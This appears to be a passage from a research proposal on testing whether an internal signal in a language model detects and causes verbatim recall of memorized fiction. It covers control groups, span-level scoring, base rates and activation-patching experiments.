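| Extractable passages of fiction | Whether the signal finds recall | Flag |
| Unseen passages with the same author, genre and predictability | Whether it only responds to style or easy text | No flag |
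| Quotations with a few words changed | Whether it finds near-verbatim recall and where it stops | Flag the recalled parts |
| New prose by the same model | Whether it responds to ordinary machine writing | No flag |

Extractable passages should also pass the comparison with unseen text, to check that the model didn't just guess them. Researchers have to measure predictability with a third model that wasn't trained on any of the passages. If they used the model under test, memorized passages would look extremely predictable, and the only unseen passages that matched them would be lists, refrains and other odd texts.

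New model prose is probably the hardest group, because a model gives most of its own sentences a high probability. This group should include clichés, refrains and factual details, which are likely to cause false alarms. Before the test, the researchers would have to search the training data for long matches and near matches to the stories, and remove any story that has one. Some paraphrased recall might remain, and correct flags on it would be counted as false alarms.

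The altered quotations need a label for each word. In "It was the best of times, it was the worst of tides", a flag should be on by the later words of the quotation and off soon after "tides", unless the model returns to the original text with "it was the age of wisdom". A flag at "It was the" is too much to expect, because many other sentences begin that way.

The score should count whole passages, or *spans*, not single tokens. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of tokens at random would flag almost every thousand-token story at least once. The researchers could count a span as found if the detector flags at least half of it, and also record how many tokens pass before the first flag. They should use one set of books to choose the averaging window and the threshold, then test them on books by different authors, because a classifier might otherwise recognize the books.

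Recalled passages are also rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 50 of 10,000 stories contain a recalled passage. A detector that finds 90 percent of these stories and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would raise about 145 flags, but only 45 would be correct. To justify its use, a signal from inside the network should also outperform token probability and divergence from a second model, which are easier to measure. In GPT-2 Large, including the inner layers barely improved idiom classification.

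An intervention would then test whether the signal plays a part in recall. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), another study of rhyming couplets, calls a site *causally active* only if replacing the activation there substantially redirects the output towards another rhyme. It is not enough that a classifier can read the coming rhyme from the activation. For recall, the researchers could change the suspected signal just before the stored passage begins and see whether the model still recites it. They would make the same change during new prose and check whether the model's continuation stays the same.

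For example, before the change, recalled passages and new prose might both stay the same in 95 percent of repeated runs with greedy decoding, since small differences between machines can alter the rest. If the change reduced this to 20 percent for recalled passages and 90 percent for new prose, the signal would be largely specific to recall. If both fell to 20 percent, the change would have disrupted the model's writing in general. Testing random changes of the same size would provide a further check.

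The reverse experiment is harder but more informative. The researchers would stop the model just after it left a stored passage and restore the signal to its level during the recitation, without supplying the missing word. If the model returned to the passage much more often than after a random change, and the same treatment did nothing in the copy that had never trained on the story, that would be evidence that the signal helps cause recall. A signal that failed this test could still flag recall without causing it, but there would be less reason to expect it to work on books outside the test.
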